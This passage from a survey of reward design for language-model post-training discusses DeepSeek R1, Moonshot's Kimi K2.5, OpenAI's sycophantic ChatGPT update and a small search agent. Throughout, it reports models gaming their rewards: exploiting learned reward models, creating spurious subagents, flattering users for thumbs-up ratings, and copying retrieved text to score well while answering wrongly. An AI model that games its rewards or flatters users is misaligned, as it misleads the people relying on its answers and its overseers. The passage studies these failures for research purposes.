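Although the first formula is a sum, its main terms seem to apply to different prompts. Reasoning prompts use the written rules, and general prompts use a reward model. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset and gets only that dataset's reward. No response is therefore scored on both correctness and human preference, and the balance between them depends largely on the mix of prompts. The formula doesn't give the scale of the learned scores, so it doesn't show how much format counts relative to helpfulness.

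DeepSeek didn't use learned rewards for reasoning tasks in R1-Zero because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training. In R1's second stage, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, since more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. Like early stopping, this limits how long the policy can exploit the preference rewards, but it doesn't change how much reward the policy would get by exploiting them.

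The model improved most on preference benchmarks during this stage. Its win rate rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Language models judge both preference benchmarks, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the training comparisons for its helpfulness model, so some of the gain may come from the policy learning to suit that kind of judge. Human votes suggest much of the gain was real. In January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, a public site for blind comparisons, in a ranking that adjusts for style.

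### Extra rewards that fade out or wait for success

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives two newer rules. The first trains an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among subagents working in parallel:

$$R = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The primary head, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures success on the whole task. Moonshot added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for creating subagents, because orchestrators tended to settle into doing everything with one agent. That head is easy to exploit because an orchestrator can create many subagents without dividing the work usefully, which the developers call "spurious parallelism." To discourage this, they added $r_{\text{finish}}$, which rewards completed subtasks.

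A policy could still satisfy both extra heads by assigning trivial subtasks that always finish. Moonshot therefore gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that only task success counted at the end. It also measured the time a task took by its longest parallel branch. If the main agent takes one step and three subagents take 10, 4 and 4, the total is 11 steps. Dividing the same work evenly would cut the total to 7, but adding idle subagents would not shorten it.

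Fading out the weights suits Moonshot's training algorithm, which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts in a group fail but two earn an extra reward of $\lambda$, each of those two gets an advantage of $0.75\lambda$, which shrinks with the weight. Under GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, the advantage would stay at 1.73.

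The timing of changes to the reward weights also matters. In Li and colleagues' Lagrangian run, the weight on brevity fell to zero only after the policy had stopped reasoning, and accuracy never recovered. Moonshot reports that accuracy and parallelism both rose smoothly, which suggests that its orchestrator kept finding successful strategies. But it gives neither the starting reward weights nor a comparison with fixed weights.

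*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this the clearest published example of its kind, but adds that the public material lacks the optimizer, data and ablation details needed to reproduce it. The meaning of one head, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, is also uncertain. The paper describes it as a reward for real speedup, but Moonshot's formula labels it a reward for creating subagents, which is much easier to exploit.

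Moonshot's second rule, Toggle, shortens reasoning. Training alternates between ordinary phases, in which only the task reward $r$ counts, and budget phases, in which the reward for response $y$ to problem $x$ is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if mean accuracy on } x < \tau \text{ or } |y| \le \text{budget}(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length and $\tau$ is an accuracy threshold. The budget for each problem is estimated at the start of training as a fixed percentile of the lengths of correct responses. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and the policy writes eight responses. If two are correct, both get the full reward regardless of length. If six are correct but only three fit the budget, only those three get any reward.

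This method takes the minimum of the correctness and brevity scores on problems the policy can already solve, and ignores length on harder ones. This avoids the failure Li and colleagues saw with the plain minimum, which gave long correct solutions no credit. A short wrong answer earns no credit in either phase, as with a gate on correctness.

Toggle shortened the output of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance. Moonshot introduced the ordinary phases because models trained only under rigid budgets failed to make use of extra tokens on complex problems. That observation supports alternating the phases, but the published results only compare the model before and after Toggle and don't test Toggle against a gate or a plain length penalty.

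For open-ended tasks, Moonshot used language models as judges, in addition to any verified rewards it had. It gave the judges several alternative rubrics to make any single one harder to exploit. Moonshot gives no formula for combining the judges' scores with the verified rewards.

DeepSeek has since avoided some of the problem by training separate models. According to its 2026 model card for V4, DeepSeek trains an expert for each domain with supervised learning and GRPO, then merges the experts into one model by on-policy distillation. Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms* explains that each expert has its own reward signals and that the final model doesn't go through a single mixed stage of reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek never has to weigh a mathematics reward against a writing reward. An expert with several rewards still needs a rule for combining them, but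 neither source gives one.

### An added reward at OpenAI

Frontier developers have mostly discussed reward combination after something went wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal," which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

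This fits the easy-head pattern, since agreeing with users is probably an easier way to win a thumbs-up than giving a better answer. Girgis and colleagues found that when GRPO standardizes a sum of heads, adding a head can also weaken an existing one, even if nobody lowers its weight. For example, adding a third head to two others cuts the effective weight of each from 0.71 to 0.58 if all three are uncorrelated and have equal weight and spread. OpenAI doesn't say whether its method worked this way.

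OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI published no formula, weights or comparison run. The commentary *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* found OpenAI's account of the decision to release the update informative, but its account of how the sycophancy arose much less so. It also criticized OpenAI for not promising to stop using binary user feedback as a reward.

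### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

A much smaller project provides more detail about such a failure. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching. The book, subtitled "What Broke & Why," covers runs on one or a few graphics cards. The agent's first reward counted only correct answers, and its performance leveled off below that of a published 3-billion-parameter agent. Verma then tried a weighted sum with five parts:

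$$R = F + B, \qquad B = w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M$$

All five terms are written rules. $F$ is the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. $G$ rewards answers supported by the retrieved text. The other three terms penalize the number of searches ($C$), repeated searches ($D$) and malformed tool calls ($M$).

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on an average of 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent's grounding score was about 88%, and it searched about once per question. At step 1,302, training collapsed and responses became extremely long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit wasn't the cause.

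The figure of one search per question suggests a simpler strategy than the one Verma describes, in which the agent had learned to search a lot and produce answers that looked well supported. A single search avoids most of the penalties for cost and repetition, and copying words from the results could satisfy a grounding check based on word overlap. The agent could score well on all of these measures without finding the right answer.

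The replacement was a gate that multiplies the behavior terms by a function of F1:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The multiplier $F\,\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma doesn't give the weights, so the table assumes that good behavior is worth 0.8.

| Answer | F1 | Behavior terms | Weighted sum | Gated reward |
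|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, good behavior | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Half right, good behavior | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| Right, no credit for behavior | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right, good behavior | 1 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.58 |

The sum ranks the half-right answer above a fully correct one that earns no credit for behavior, and the gate reverses that order. But because F1 is continuous, the half-right answer would again rank higher if good behavior were worth more than about 1.6.

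The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers. An agent that fails after thirty searches earns 0, as does one that fails after a single search, so the reward doesn't discourage needless searching on questions the agent can't answer. For tasks so hard that the agent almost never answers correctly, Verma suggests starting with supervised training, giving partial credit or using easier questions.

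Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. The book's ablations suggest that the gate seems to have helped, but that the original collapse may have had more than one cause. When Verma later removed the gate from the finished system, training did not collapse, though performance was worse and declined. That system also used Clip-Cov, a technique that keeps a policy's outputs from becoming too uniform, and turning it off made training less steady.

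Another ablation conflicts with the results of Li and colleagues, who found correctness alone to be a dependable reward. When trained on F1 alone, Verma's agent collapsed by about step 600 and made many needless tool calls. Verma attributes this to relying on a single reward, because several different rewards are less likely to stop providing a useful signal at the same time. The tasks also differed, as Li and colleagues trained models to write single answers, while Verma's agent had to make a series of decisions that F1 didn't score directly.

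Tests that removed one behavior term at a time were incomplete, so the book can't show which terms the agent needed. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty near step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty hadn't started.

### Why these reports rarely identify the best rule

To learn which rule would have prevented a failure, developers would have to repeat the run with only the rule changed. That is expensive at full scale, and a company with a faulty product has more reason to restore the old version than to reproduce the fault under other rules. Successful runs are no easier to interpret. Llama 2's switch and DeepSeek-R1's sums were used alongside new data, limits on training time and other safeguards, any of which could have prevented exploitation.

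Changes unrelated to rewards can also matter more than the choice of rule. Two of the largest gains in Verma's project came from letting the agent take four turns per question and from describing the search tool more accurately. The first change raised accuracy on questions that need several searches by about 15 points. If Verma had introduced these changes together with the gate, the gains might have been attributed to the gate.

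Developers also can't safely guess what a different weight would have done. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several weightings for training language models to write process models, which are structured descriptions of workflows. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.662 on syntax when syntax received 60% of the weight, compared with 0.926 when the reward didn't favor any quality. With Qwen2.5 14B, every weighted reward improved pragmatic quality at the expense of syntax, whichever quality it was supposed to favor. If the primary score falls during training, raising its weight may therefore lower it further.
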